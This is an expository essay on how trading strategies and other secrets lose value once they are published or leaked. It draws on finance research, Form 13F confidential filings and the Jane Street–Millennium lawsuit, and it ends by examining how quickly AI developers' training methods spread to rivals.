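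Publication also changed which strategies made and lost money together. Before publication, a strategy tended to gain about 0.75% when the average unpublished strategy gained 1%, and its returns were almost unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, the link to unpublished strategies nearly vanished, and the strategy tended to gain about 0.64% when the average published one gained 1%. This makes sense if the same funds trade many published strategies, since they would push all of them up when they invest and down when they withdraw. Luck doesn't explain the change well, because there is no reason for a pattern that was a fluke to start moving with other published patterns.

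The evidence that trading costs keep a strategy's return high is stronger than the evidence that they slow its decline after publication. Traders should find it harder to compete away a return in the shares of small companies, in shares that seldom trade, or in shares whose prices move sharply for reasons specific to the company. Strategies that relied on such shares did have higher returns after publication, but in most cases their returns had also been higher before. Only one of McLean and Pontiff's measures, the dollar value of trading, showed a clearly smaller fall where trading was difficult.

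McLean and Pontiff also point out that returns fell further for stronger predictors, as expected if traders go after the biggest profits first. A predictor that originally earned 0.98% a month, instead of the average 0.58%, fell by about 0.22 percentage points more after publication. However, 0.21 points of that extra fall had already occurred before publication, so the pattern is little evidence of the effect of publication itself. Early readers may have picked the best strategies, but luck would produce the same result, because the highest returns in any set of studies tend to be the ones most inflated by chance.

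Returns that pay investors for bearing risk should survive disclosure better than others. To test this, Chen and colleagues checked how the original studies explained their predictors. The 34 predictors attributed to risk lost about 66% of their return after the sample ended, compared with 43% for the rest. The difference is only marginally significant, but the risk-based group did not hold up better. Chen and colleagues conclude that academics often mistook pricing errors for payments for risk. A plausible explanation of why a profit should last therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will.

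### Publication or cheaper computing

Many of these studies came out around 2000, when computers, data and trading were all becoming cheaper. Traders might have found the patterns without the studies. If so, returns would have fallen at about the same time anyway, and the 58% figure would overstate the effect of publication.

Chen and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this view. For each published predictor, they collected the accounting ratios, usually about 6,000, that no journal had vetted but that would have looked statistically significant over the same years. The published predictors later kept 53% of their original return, and the unvetted ratios kept 51%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the published predictors should have lost much more than the unvetted ratios.

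The comparison is imperfect because many of the computer's patterns overlap with published research. Its best ones involved company investment, share issues and inventories, all of which academics have written about. A fund that reads a study on inventories and trades on it will also erode the profit from dozens of similar unpublished ratios. The unpublished patterns may therefore have lost value partly because similar ones were published.

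The dates don't settle the matter either. When Chen and colleagues split the data where each study's sample ended, average returns fell from 0.72% to 0.37% a month. When they split it at the end of 2004, by which time fast internet access was widely available, returns fell from 0.71% to 0.31%. Stock returns are too noisy to show which date fits better. For a single predictor, the average monthly return over five years has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, more than the typical predictor earned after its sample ended.

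Pooling the predictors gives more precise estimates, but those estimates conflict. In one regression, Chen and colleagues allowed for a separate change after 2004. Leaving aside predictors attributed to risk, they found that returns fell by 57% of their original level at that date and by only 3% at the end of the sample. McLean and Pontiff tried to deal with the same problem by removing any change that affected all predictors in the same month, and still found a 53% fall after publication. The disagreement may be because Chen and colleagues had nearly ten more years of data and a larger set of predictors.

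Foreign markets can also help separate the explanations, since people everywhere can read American journals. Jacobs and Müller followed 241 predictors from 1980 to 2015 in the United States and 38 other countries, using the same method in each. In the United States, average monthly returns fell from 0.74% in the original samples to 0.47% between the end of the samples and publication, and to 0.29% after publication. Using a regression, they estimated the post-publication fall at 62%, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable post-publication fall. Average monthly returns in these markets were 0.37–0.48% during the original samples and 0.42–0.56% after publication, depending on how Jacobs and Müller combined the markets.

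Cheaper computing alone cannot easily explain this, because computers and the internet also became cheaper in Japan and Britain. Publication alone cannot easily explain it either. Jacobs and Müller suggest that investors face barriers to trading abroad, so fewer of them compete for the same profits there. To test this, they looked only at large companies and at predictors that had been similarly profitable in America and abroad. Among the very largest companies, returns fell by 76–82% in America and 25–38% abroad, although most of their foreign estimates were still too uncertain to establish a fall.

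Publication probably reduces a strategy's profit where enough investors have the money, data and market access to act on what they read. This would explain why the fall is large in the United States and faint elsewhere, and why it is hard to separate from the effect of the spread of cheap computing. It would also mean that the decay depends on the market as well as the idea, since the same idea lost more than half its value in one country and little or none in another.

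A pattern's returns can also look best while the pattern is disappearing. In the earlier example, news of the pattern pushes a $100 share straight to $101.50, so anyone who already owned the share makes $1.50 at once, leaving little for later buyers. *Understanding Alpha Decay* (Penasse, 2022) shows that researchers can mistake such one-off gains for evidence that the pattern will last. Gains that come after publication hide part of the decay, while earlier gains make returns in the middle period look too good. In that case, the effect of luck could exceed McLean and Pontiff's supposed upper bound.

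McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft has weak evidence of this effect, which should be strongest for strategies that hold the same stocks for a long time, because new buyers push up the price of shares the strategy still owns. Returns on those strategies rose by 21% in the first year after publication, while returns across all strategies fell by 16%. The pattern reversed in the second year, and the estimates are noisy. Across all strategies, the largest falls came in the third and fourth years after publication, when returns were more than 0.40 points below their original level. A firm whose secret gets out may therefore have a couple of years before it takes the full loss.

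### Whether AI speeds up the decay

If cheap computers helped traders compete away published patterns, AI might do it faster. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, a Systematically Biased post, predicts this for two reasons, though the prediction is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. AI speeds up the search for patterns, and it lowers the cost of building a system that trades on them, which should bring in more competitors. The post cites as a precedent the early 2000s, when returns weakened across several kinds of quantitative strategy, including pairs trading, which bets that two shares that usually move together will do so again after they drift apart.

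Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put numbers on the idea with a theoretical model. They describe decay by its half-life, the time a pattern takes to lose half its profit:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which a pattern would fade without AI, and δ is the extra fading that AI causes. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. The value of δ grows with the share of investors who use AI and with how similar their AI systems' forecasts are. With 70% of investors using AI and a similarity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model gives a half-life of 18 months. A pattern that earns 1.00% a month at first would then earn 0.25% a month after three years, instead of about 0.65% without AI.

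These results depend on how often different AI systems find the same patterns. If their forecasts were unrelated, δ would be zero and AI would not shorten the half-life. The results also assume steady decay, so a pattern eventually earns almost nothing, whereas McLean and Pontiff found that returns more than five years after publication were still about 40% of their original level. The parts of the paper that Meng and Chen call empirical are simulations tuned to resemble real data, and they don't measure whether actual strategies now fade faster.

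An earlier increase in competition seems to have made the eventual loss larger without bringing it forward. In their 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff looked separately at predictors published from 1999 onwards, when they expected more institutional money to be following quantitative strategies. Returns on these predictors rose in the first two years after publication, then settled about 57% below their original level. However, the sample is small and predates modern AI.

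### The strategies that never reach a journal

All these estimates come from strategies that someone chose to publish. A professor gains reputation from publishing and may have no fund to trade with, but a trading firm that finds the same pattern has reason to keep it secret. *Systematically Biased* notes that practitioners have little reason to disclose a strategy that is not already widely known, especially one that can absorb only a small amount of money. The public record may therefore omit the strategies whose owners had the most to lose, and the average published strategy may be a poor guide to how much a firm's best secret strategy would lose if published.

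The published record may understate the loss, because traders may find a pattern before academics do. Jacobs and Müller mention the possibility that academics, working with older data, write about patterns that professionals are already exploiting. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm earns 2.00% a month from a pattern only it knows, until a few rivals find the pattern and cut the return to 1.00%. An academic then measures 1.00% and publishes, and the return drops to 0.42%. The published record would show a loss of 58%, but the firm would have lost 79% of its original return.

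In their 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff looked for signs that professionals were competing for patterns before academics wrote about them. Such competition should have made a pattern's return decline during the period covered by the original study, but they found no decline. However, the test could easily miss patterns whose returns professionals had already eliminated, because a pattern that had been fading for years would have been less likely to be published.

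A real firm also loses a larger share of its profit than the headline figures suggest, because the test portfolios leave out trading costs. If trading costs 0.40% a month, the firm's monthly profit from the predictor in the worked example falls from 0.34% before publication to 0.02% afterwards. That is a 94% drop, compared with 43% for the return before costs. Firms with lower costs would lose a smaller share and could keep trading after others had stopped.

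Other secrets may lose less value when published than these strategies did. McLean and Pontiff studied only predictors that anyone can build from public data, so a reader needed little more than the article to copy one. By contrast, investors have counted cars in satellite images of shops such as Walmart and Target to estimate sales before the companies report them. A rival who reads about this method still has to buy the images and learn to process them. Until enough rivals do, the original firm keeps much of its profit.

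## What trading firms hide and what secrecy earns them

Researchers can study the stocks that a fund tried to hide, even though they can't study strategies it never publishes. US law makes large investors publish their holdings every quarter but lets them ask for a delay. The requests show which positions funds most want to keep secret. Most of those positions eventually become public, so researchers can check how well the investments performed.

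### Stocks that funds ask to hide

An investment manager with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities must report its quarter-end holdings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 13F, which is public. The form is due within 45 days of the quarter's end. To keep a holding off the public form, the manager has to explain the strategy to the SEC position by position and show how disclosure would harm it. The SEC can then grant confidential treatment, usually for up to a year. This hides the position from the public but not from the SEC, and AI rules could use a similar arrangement.

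Few institutional investors ask to keep holdings confidential. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* covers filings from 1999 to 2007, and only 232 of the 3,134 institutions in its final sample had made a confidential one. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy people and institutions, made up about 30% of the institutions but 56% of the confidential filings. When a hedge fund hid holdings, it hid about a third of its portfolio by value on average, compared with about a tenth for banks and insurers. The hedge funds most likely to make these requests were large, traded often and put much of their money into a few stocks.

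The hidden stocks tended to be in smaller companies that few analysts follow. They were also nearly twice as likely as disclosed stocks to be recent takeover targets (7.5% against 4.1%). If a buyer offers $50 a share for a company, the shares may trade at $48 because the deal could collapse. A fund that has studied the deal and expects it to go through can buy at $48 and make $2 a share if it does. The offer is public, so the fund is hiding its judgment of the deal.

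Funds mostly hid positions that they were still building. A hidden position grew to 6.55 times its initial size on average, compared with 3.03 times for a disclosed one, and took about two and a half quarters to peak instead of one. In 73% of cases, the fund had sold the hidden position by the time the public learned of it. In most of the others, it bought no more in the following quarter. Secrecy was therefore valuable to a fund mainly while it was still trading.

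The hidden positions also did better than the same funds' disclosed positions over the same months. For positions that stayed hidden for a year, the advantage was 5.2% or 7.5%, depending on how Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for risk. *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?* (Aragon, Hertzel and Shi, 2013) also found unusually high returns on hidden positions. It found that managers were more likely to hide stocks that are hard to trade in quantity. A fund has to buy such stocks slowly, and anyone who knows it will keep buying can buy first and sell to it at a higher price.

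These returns show that funds hid their better ideas, but not how much they gained by hiding them, since the stocks might have risen anyway. Refused requests give better evidence of that gain. The SEC refused about 17% of confidential filings, which forced the funds to reveal the positions within six business days. When these forced disclosures came within six months of the end of the quarter, the stocks rose about 1.2% more than expected over the 11 trading days around the disclosure. Prices did not reliably move when funds revealed positions on their own schedule after a similar delay.

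Suppose a fund has bought $10 million of a stock and plans to reach $65 million, which is roughly how much the average hidden position grew. If disclosure raises the price by 1.2%, the remaining $55 million of purchases will cost about $660,000 more, or 1% of the finished position. If the position would otherwise have beaten the fund's disclosed holdings by 5.2–7.5% over a year, early disclosure removes between an eighth and a fifth of that advantage. The loss could be larger, because copycats may keep buying after the first few days. But it is probably smaller than the loss of roughly half that McLean and Pontiff found for published strategies, because a published study explains how to pick the stocks, while Form 13F lists only the stocks that a fund held on one day.

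A firm that trades by computer may worry that rivals could work out its method from a complete list of its holdings. In August 2007 D. E. Shaw, one of the largest quantitative managers, filed a blank Form 13F and asked the SEC to keep its holdings confidential, arguing that other investors were copying its strategies. The SEC refused in October, and the firm then disclosed 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. The SEC refused every request that D. E. Shaw made during the period Agarwal and colleagues studied. The 2007 request still delayed disclosure by about ten weeks, and a delay that long can make a list of holdings much less useful to rivals if the firm trades often.

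Confidential treatment can also mislead people who rely on the public record. In August 1997 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, reported its well-known 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo confidentially, so the stake did not appear on its public form. The omission confused investors, and Wells Fargo's share price fell 5.8% in an hour.

### How much funds lose once they start to disclose

*The impact of portfolio disclosure on hedge fund performance* (Shi, 2017) compared funds' returns before and after their first Form 13F, which discloses holdings. It found that funds did worse after they began filing, and that their returns moved more closely with those of other funds in the same style. The fall was about 2.7 percentage points a year, according to *Does Portfolio Disclosure Make Money Smarter?* (Kang, Sinclair and Xeno, 2023). It was concentrated among funds with more to lose from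 disclosure, such as those whose forms revealed a larger share of their assets and those with stocks that are hard to trade.

Growth could explain part of this. A manager has to start filing when its holdings pass $100 million, and larger funds often earn less because their own trades move prices. Shi (2011) tested this explanation in *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance, Fees, and Flows*, an earlier version of the study. Returns did not drop suddenly when funds passed $80 million or $120 million, and they did not drop for funds that passed $100 million but did not have to file because they held other kinds of assets. This is good evidence that disclosure itself lowered returns, but the size of the effect is less certain, since the earlier version put it at about 4% a year.

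Disclosure helped investors even as it reduced returns. Kang and colleagues found that the funds that attracted the most new money went on to outperform those that attracted the least, but only among funds that filed Form 13F. The performance gap was 3.5 percentage points a year larger among filers than among non-filers. Investors were apparently using the forms to find good managers. A skilled manager might therefore hope to attract money by disclosing, but in the earlier version of Shi's paper, funds took in less new money once they began to file.

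Even a complete Form 13F omits short positions, many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and any stock that a fund buys and sells within the quarter. In *Unobserved Performance of Hedge Funds*, Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2023) measured how much of each firm's return its disclosed shares could not explain. Firms with the most unexplained return beat those with the least by 6.36% a year after adjusting for risk. They also tended to use short selling, derivatives, trading within the quarter and confidential filings more. This fits the idea that funds earn most from what outsiders cannot see, but it doesn't show that disclosure would have reduced their earnings.

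### Funds that tell their own investors little

Some funds are also secretive towards the people whose money they manage. Kuzmina, Kelly and Gorovyy studied this in *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* (2020), using private ratings from a large US investor in hedge funds. Each March from 2007 to 2009, the investor scored the funds it dealt with, 192 in all, on how willingly they had shared information about their positions, trades and returns over the previous year. The researchers treated every fund below the most open rating as secretive.

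In the rising market of April 2006 to March 2007, secretive funds earned 0.19 percentage points a month more than open ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. From April 2008 to March 2009, during the financial crisis, they earned about one percentage point a month less. In October 2008 alone, secretive funds lost 6.7% and open funds 2.2%, relative to a risk-free investment. Kuzmina and colleagues still found the crisis gap when they compared funds with similar strategies, although it was less certain in the narrowest comparisons. A fund's secrecy in 2007 did not predict whether it would do better or worse later.

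Skilled managers should have done at least as well as others in both periods. The secretive funds instead earned a small premium in good years and lost heavily in the crash, which suggests that they were taking more risk. The researchers could not identify that risk, since secretive funds did not borrow more or hold fewer stocks than open ones. Managers who overstated their returns would produce a similar pattern, because a crash makes this harder to hide. The study covers only one crash and only the funds that one investor followed.

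This result is compatible with the findings on Form 13F. Hiding a position from the public keeps rivals from copying it. A fund's own investors mostly want information to check what the manager is doing with their money, so a manager who withholds it may be avoiding that check. The two kinds of secrecy overlapped little, since only 17% of the funds that were secretive with their investors ever asked the SEC for confidential treatment. An AI developer that tells its investors little may similarly be hiding a weakness rather than a breakthrough.

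### Jane Street's lawsuit over a leaked strategy

The Form 13F studies measure the disclosure of positions, while a 2024 lawsuit concerned the alleged leak of a whole strategy. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, accused two of its former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, of stealing a secret strategy for trading options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The strategy earned Jane Street about $1 billion in 2023.

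Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes how it developed the strategy. Its staff began studying the market in 2018 and found an opportunity so counterintuitive that colleagues doubted it was real. In 2023 they tested it with trades they expected to be "expensive" but informative. The team grew from five people to about 25, and in the second half of that year profits rose to several times their earlier level. According to Jane Street, no competitor had found the same opportunity.

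One of the traders, Douglas Schadewald, had worried about leaks while he was still at Jane Street. He called the strategy "IP sensitive", using the abbreviation for intellectual property, and wanted to be sure that colleagues were not discussing it with brokers or friends. He suggested leaving its profits out of the firm's internal accounts because their size might make other employees curious. In February 2024 he resigned to join Millennium, and his colleague Daniel Spottiswood followed within weeks.

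Jane Street said its profit from the strategy fell by 50% in March and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. It estimated that it lost more than $150 million in profits over February and March, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). Schadewald called this "not only wrong, but impossible", because he and Spottiswood had earned about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He denied using Jane Street's secrets and suggested that the firm had lost money because it took extreme risks. Spottiswood also denied wrongdoing and said he relied on general skills and public information.

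The two figures could both be correct, because a rival's bids could halve the larger firm's profit on every trade while the rival earned only on the few trades it won. A loss almost 40 times the rival's gain would still be extreme, especially because Millennium limited how much the traders could lose in a day.

Later results weakened Jane Street's case further. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024), the defendants said in a court filing made public in October 2024 that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two traders left. If so, the leak did not destroy the strategy's value. Jane Street might have earned even more without a rival, but the record results make that loss much harder to prove.

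The lawsuit also exposed part of the secret. At a hearing in April 2024, Jane Street's lawyer feared that even naming the country involved would lead others to begin "picking apart" the details. The defendants' lawyers then accidentally revealed that it was India. At the same hearing, the judge refused to stop Millennium and the traders from using the disputed strategy, because money could compensate Jane Street if it proved its case. The two sides settled in December 2024 without publishing the terms, so no court decided whether the traders had taken a secret or what it was worth.

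Press reports about the lawsuit also drew the attention of India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India. In an interim order in July 2025, the regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. It alleged that on certain days the firm pushed the index up by buying large amounts of shares and futures in the morning, while placing much larger bets in the options market that the index would fall. The firm then allegedly sold the shares and futures later in the day. The regulator barred Jane Street from the market and ordered it to deposit about 48 billion rupees ($570 million) in alleged illegal gains. Jane Street denied the accusation, deposited the money and appealed.

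The order does not establish that these trades were the strategy in the lawsuit, and the allegations were contested. But secrecy can protect a profit from regulators as well as rivals, and a firm that sues to defend a secret risks exposing the profit to both. The case is better evidence of how much firms believe their secrets are worth than of how much they lose from a leak. Jane Street had not sued a former employee in its 24 years, and it accepted this publicity to try to stop the two traders.

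### Contracts, paid leave and what firms publish

Jane Street relied mainly on confidentiality agreements. Schadewald's agreements covered trading methods, the products the firm traded and how profitable it was, including information he held only in his memory. They did not cover his general skills and experience or what he knew before he joined, and much of the dispute was about which of his knowledge was covered. Jane Street also used passwords, encryption and limits on who could see sensitive data.

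It does not usually ask employees to sign non-compete agreements, which forbid someone who leaves from joining a rival for a fixed period. Many other trading firms do, and they often pay the employee during that period, sometimes for a year or more. A non-compete agreement is easier to enforce than a confidentiality agreement, because a firm can see where a former employee works more easily than whether they are using its secrets. The delay also makes the employee's knowledge less valuable. If a strategy loses half its profit every 18 months, a one-year delay removes about 37% of what a rival could gain from it.

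Jane Street attributes its success partly to a culture in which employees work together openly, and gives this as its reason for not requiring non-compete agreements. A firm that shares ideas widely among its staff can develop them faster, but more employees can then take those ideas to a competitor. Dividing staff into small teams that know little of each other's work limits the damage from leaks, but may slow the spread of good ideas.

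Trading firms publish some of their work. The investment firm AQR allowed its employee Wes McKinney to release pandas, a free data-handling library that programmers now use in many fields. Jane Street has released many of the tools it built for OCaml, its main programming language. Releasing such tools helps a firm recruit programmers, and outsiders may improve them. The tools reveal almost nothing about which trades make money, so rivals can use them without reducing the firm's profit.

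### Why the Medallion fund stopped taking outside money

The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a quantitative trading firm in New York, is the best-known example of a strategy that its owners kept for themselves. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Medallion earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Although such returns could have attracted far more money, the fund stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by 2005. Since then it has been almost entirely for the firm's owners and employees.

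The reason is limited capacity. Medallion makes large numbers of short-lived trades, and each becomes less profitable as the fund puts more money into it. Renaissance has therefore kept the fund at around $10 billion or less and paid out profits instead of letting them accumulate.

Suppose a strategy can use at most $10 billion and makes $4 billion a year. If the owners supply all the money, they keep the full $4 billion. If they let outsiders add another $10 billion, the strategy still makes $4 billion, but half now belongs to the outsiders. Even if the owners take 40% of the outsiders' profit as a fee, they end up with $2.8 billion.

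This calculation applies only once the owners are rich enough. In its early years Renaissance needed outside money and had to tell investors enough to get it. After the profits from its Medallion fund had made its staff wealthy, the fund no longer needed outside money, and Renaissance had little reason to reveal anything that might help a rival. It still sells the public other funds, which can absorb more money but have earned much lower returns. Secrecy only partly explains Medallion's record, because the fund also depends on skilled staff, good data and low trading costs.

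### What makes a strategy worth hiding

Limited capacity encourages secrecy by making outside money less useful, as at Medallion, and each new competitor more costly. If an opportunity can produce only $1 billion a year, whatever a rival takes comes out of the owner's profit. For this reason, Jane Street argued, a large competitor using its strategy could not have gone unnoticed. But in a fast-growing market, a firm can lose share to a rival and still earn more than before, as may have happened in India.

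To be worth guarding, a secret also needs to be hard to discover but easy to copy. By its own account, Jane Street spent years finding its opportunity, while the two traders could use it within weeks of leaving. Much of what the firm had paid for was the knowledge that an unlikely idea worked, which one person can tell another in a sentence. Secrecy adds little when rivals would soon find the idea themselves, or would need years to copy it even after hearing of it.

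The third condition is that the owner can profit without customers. Jane Street and Medallion trade with their own money, so they don't have to show anyone what they can do. A hedge fund that manages other people's money has to persuade investors, and may reveal its past returns and some of its reasoning to do so. A company that sells a product has to reveal even more, because customers can see what the product does.

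These conditions can change. Funds in the Form 13F studies hid stocks while they were buying them and seldom needed to once they had finished. Medallion became more closed as its owners grew richer. A firm may therefore guard an idea closely one year and have no reason to guard the same idea the next.

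## How quickly AI advances reach rivals

A training method, unlike a trading pattern, works just as well after rivals adopt it, so the developer that found it loses only its lead. How much that loss matters depends on what the developer was using the method for.

Suppose a certain amount of AI work costs every developer $10 to supply, and competition keeps the price close to $10. One developer finds a method that cuts its cost to $5. While rivals lack the method, the developer can charge $9.90 and make a profit of $4.90. Once they have it, competition pushes the price towards $5 and customers get most of the saving. Disclosure can therefore destroy as much profit in AI sales as it does in trading. But a developer that uses the AI in its own research still pays $5 for work that used to cost $10, even if rivals have the method too.

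A developer that mainly wants to stay ahead loses more when a method spreads. If the method speeds up everyone's research equally, nobody gains ground, so it helps in the race only while rivals lack it. There is therefore no single figure for the loss in AI like the loss of about half that McLean and Pontiff found for published trading strategies. The loss depends on how much of a developer's lead comes from its methods and how quickly rivals can get them.

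### How much secret methods contribute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of the difference between language models comes from computing power and how much from methods. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and a figure for the computing power used in training. They then fitted this equation:

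ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of that score, a scale on which going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and c is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The term δ depends on when the model came out and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν, the "secret sauce", depends on who made the model. The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

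The researchers can use the equation to express better methods as an equivalent increase in computing power. They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times as much computing power raised the log-odds by 0.79. The log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last third of the period than for models from the first third with the same computing power and the same kind of developer. Using 7.5 times as much computing power would have the same effect, since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. All of this shared gain had appeared by the middle third, which ended in mid-2024. Developers may have been sharing less by then, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

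Mertens and colleagues also broke down the rise in the top score over the period, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They did the same for the drop in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Top score (30.2% to 84.6%) | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
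| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training computation grew about 5,000-fold, enough on its own to raise the score by more than it actually rose. Computing power accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which the researchers summarise as 80–90%. Methods mattered far more among small models. The computing power needed to reach 15% fell 50-fold, and developers' own methods contributed about as much to this drop as shared progress did.

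Some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than the small developers that served as the baseline. Microsoft's advantage was about 60-fold and DeepSeek's only 2.3-fold. But ν also reflects data quality, engineering skill and the use of a larger model as a teacher. The study counts only the computation used for the model itself, so a developer that trains a small model on a large one's answers looks more efficient than it is. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among the ten main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for who made them and when.

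The study's evidence is much weaker for the companies with the most to hide. Its estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage. The data include few of these companies' models, and outsiders estimated the training computation of the large closed ones. Leaving out those computation estimates did not change the study's main result.

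The study also covers only released models, so it misses any method that a developer uses purely in-house. It relies mainly on one benchmark, although results were similar on a mathematics test, where computing power explained about three quarters of performance at the top. The data end in March 2025. The researchers excluded ten models trained to reason at length before answering, because they had no figures for the computing power used during that reasoning. Including these models made frontier progress depend less on scale. The exclusion matters because reasoning was the most important new method of the period, and OpenAI at first kept it secret.

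### What a method is worth when computing power dominates

The 80–90% figure comes from comparing models trained at enormously different scales. Rivals with similar budgets differ much less in computing power, so a better method can decide which of them is ahead.

An advance can also be worth a great deal of money. If a developer plans to spend $5 billion on computing for its next model and finds a method that halves the computing it needs, it saves $2.5 billion. Budgets of this size are realistic, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Leading AI companies* by the research group Epoch AI. The more computing power a developer uses, the more it saves from the same percentage cut.

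The developer could instead spend the full $5 billion and get a model that would otherwise have cost $10 billion. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, this would raise a score of 50% to about 56%. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, spending doubles every six months, so the method would put the developer six months ahead of rivals of the same size. If those rivals learn the method, the developer still needs only half as much computing for a given result, but it loses its lead.

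### Methods that work better at larger scale

The same method may help a large developer much more than a small one. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed the components of a small model one at a time and measured how much extra computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

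Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that one innovation, the transformer, became more valuable with scale. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM. At a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer, and at a higher level 29 times as much. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold saving in computing power. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, added a factor of 3.7. These two innovations made up 88% of the total gain that the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

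The largest transformer in these tests had 29 million parameters, compared with 70 billion in Llama 2 70B, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. If the pattern is right, a leaked method most helps the few rivals with comparable computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has the computing power to use it. A leader in that position would have good reason to hide its methods from its largest competitors, but little to fear from small ones reading them.

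Gundlach and colleagues also point out that such methods are hard to recognise early, because they may look unimpressive in a cheap test or even make a small model worse. A developer may have to spend heavily to learn that one works at full scale. Anyone who hears the result avoids that expense, much as Jane Street's rivals could have profited from hearing that an unlikely idea worked.

This research makes the 80–90% figure harder to interpret. Mertens and colleagues used an equation in which a better method multiplies computing power by the same factor at every scale. If a method helps large models more than small ones, their estimate likely attributes some of its benefit to computing power. Methods may therefore contribute more at the frontier than the figure suggests.

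### Publication and the knowledge that something is possible

The transformer and Chinchilla scaling spread easily because researchers at Google and DeepMind published them. Leading developers now publish less, but they can keep an idea secret only until someone else publishes it. When DeepSeek released multi-head latent attention, its memory-saving design, any competitor that had privately found something similar lost exclusive use of it. Large developers can also use published ideas, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, so publication does not necessarily help smaller companies catch up.

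A rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed after the first showed it was possible. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it did not explain how to train one. Several developers followed within months, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than these intervals.

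AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a better documented example. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design set out to reproduce it, and within seven months had built RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have needed only about half as much computing power. The team published its work in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2.

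Both cases suggest that once a result is public, hiding the method delays rivals by only months. Hiding the result as well should delay them longer, because they then have to think of the idea and pursue it without knowing that it works. Someone is still likely to discover the method independently when many researchers are working on the same problem. But a rival that has seen the result can stop dividing its effort among several approaches and concentrate on the one that must have succeeded.

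Copying also takes time and money. Epoch AI estimates that a rival who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't simply copy what the leaders have found.

### Staff who change employers

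Someone who has worked on a method can tell a new employer which approaches worked and which failed. A single method can have billions of dollars at stake, so rivals can afford to pay such people very well, and even DeepMind has lost researchers to competitors. Recent lawsuits suggest that former employers will struggle to stop this in court.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but allowed xAI to revise it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

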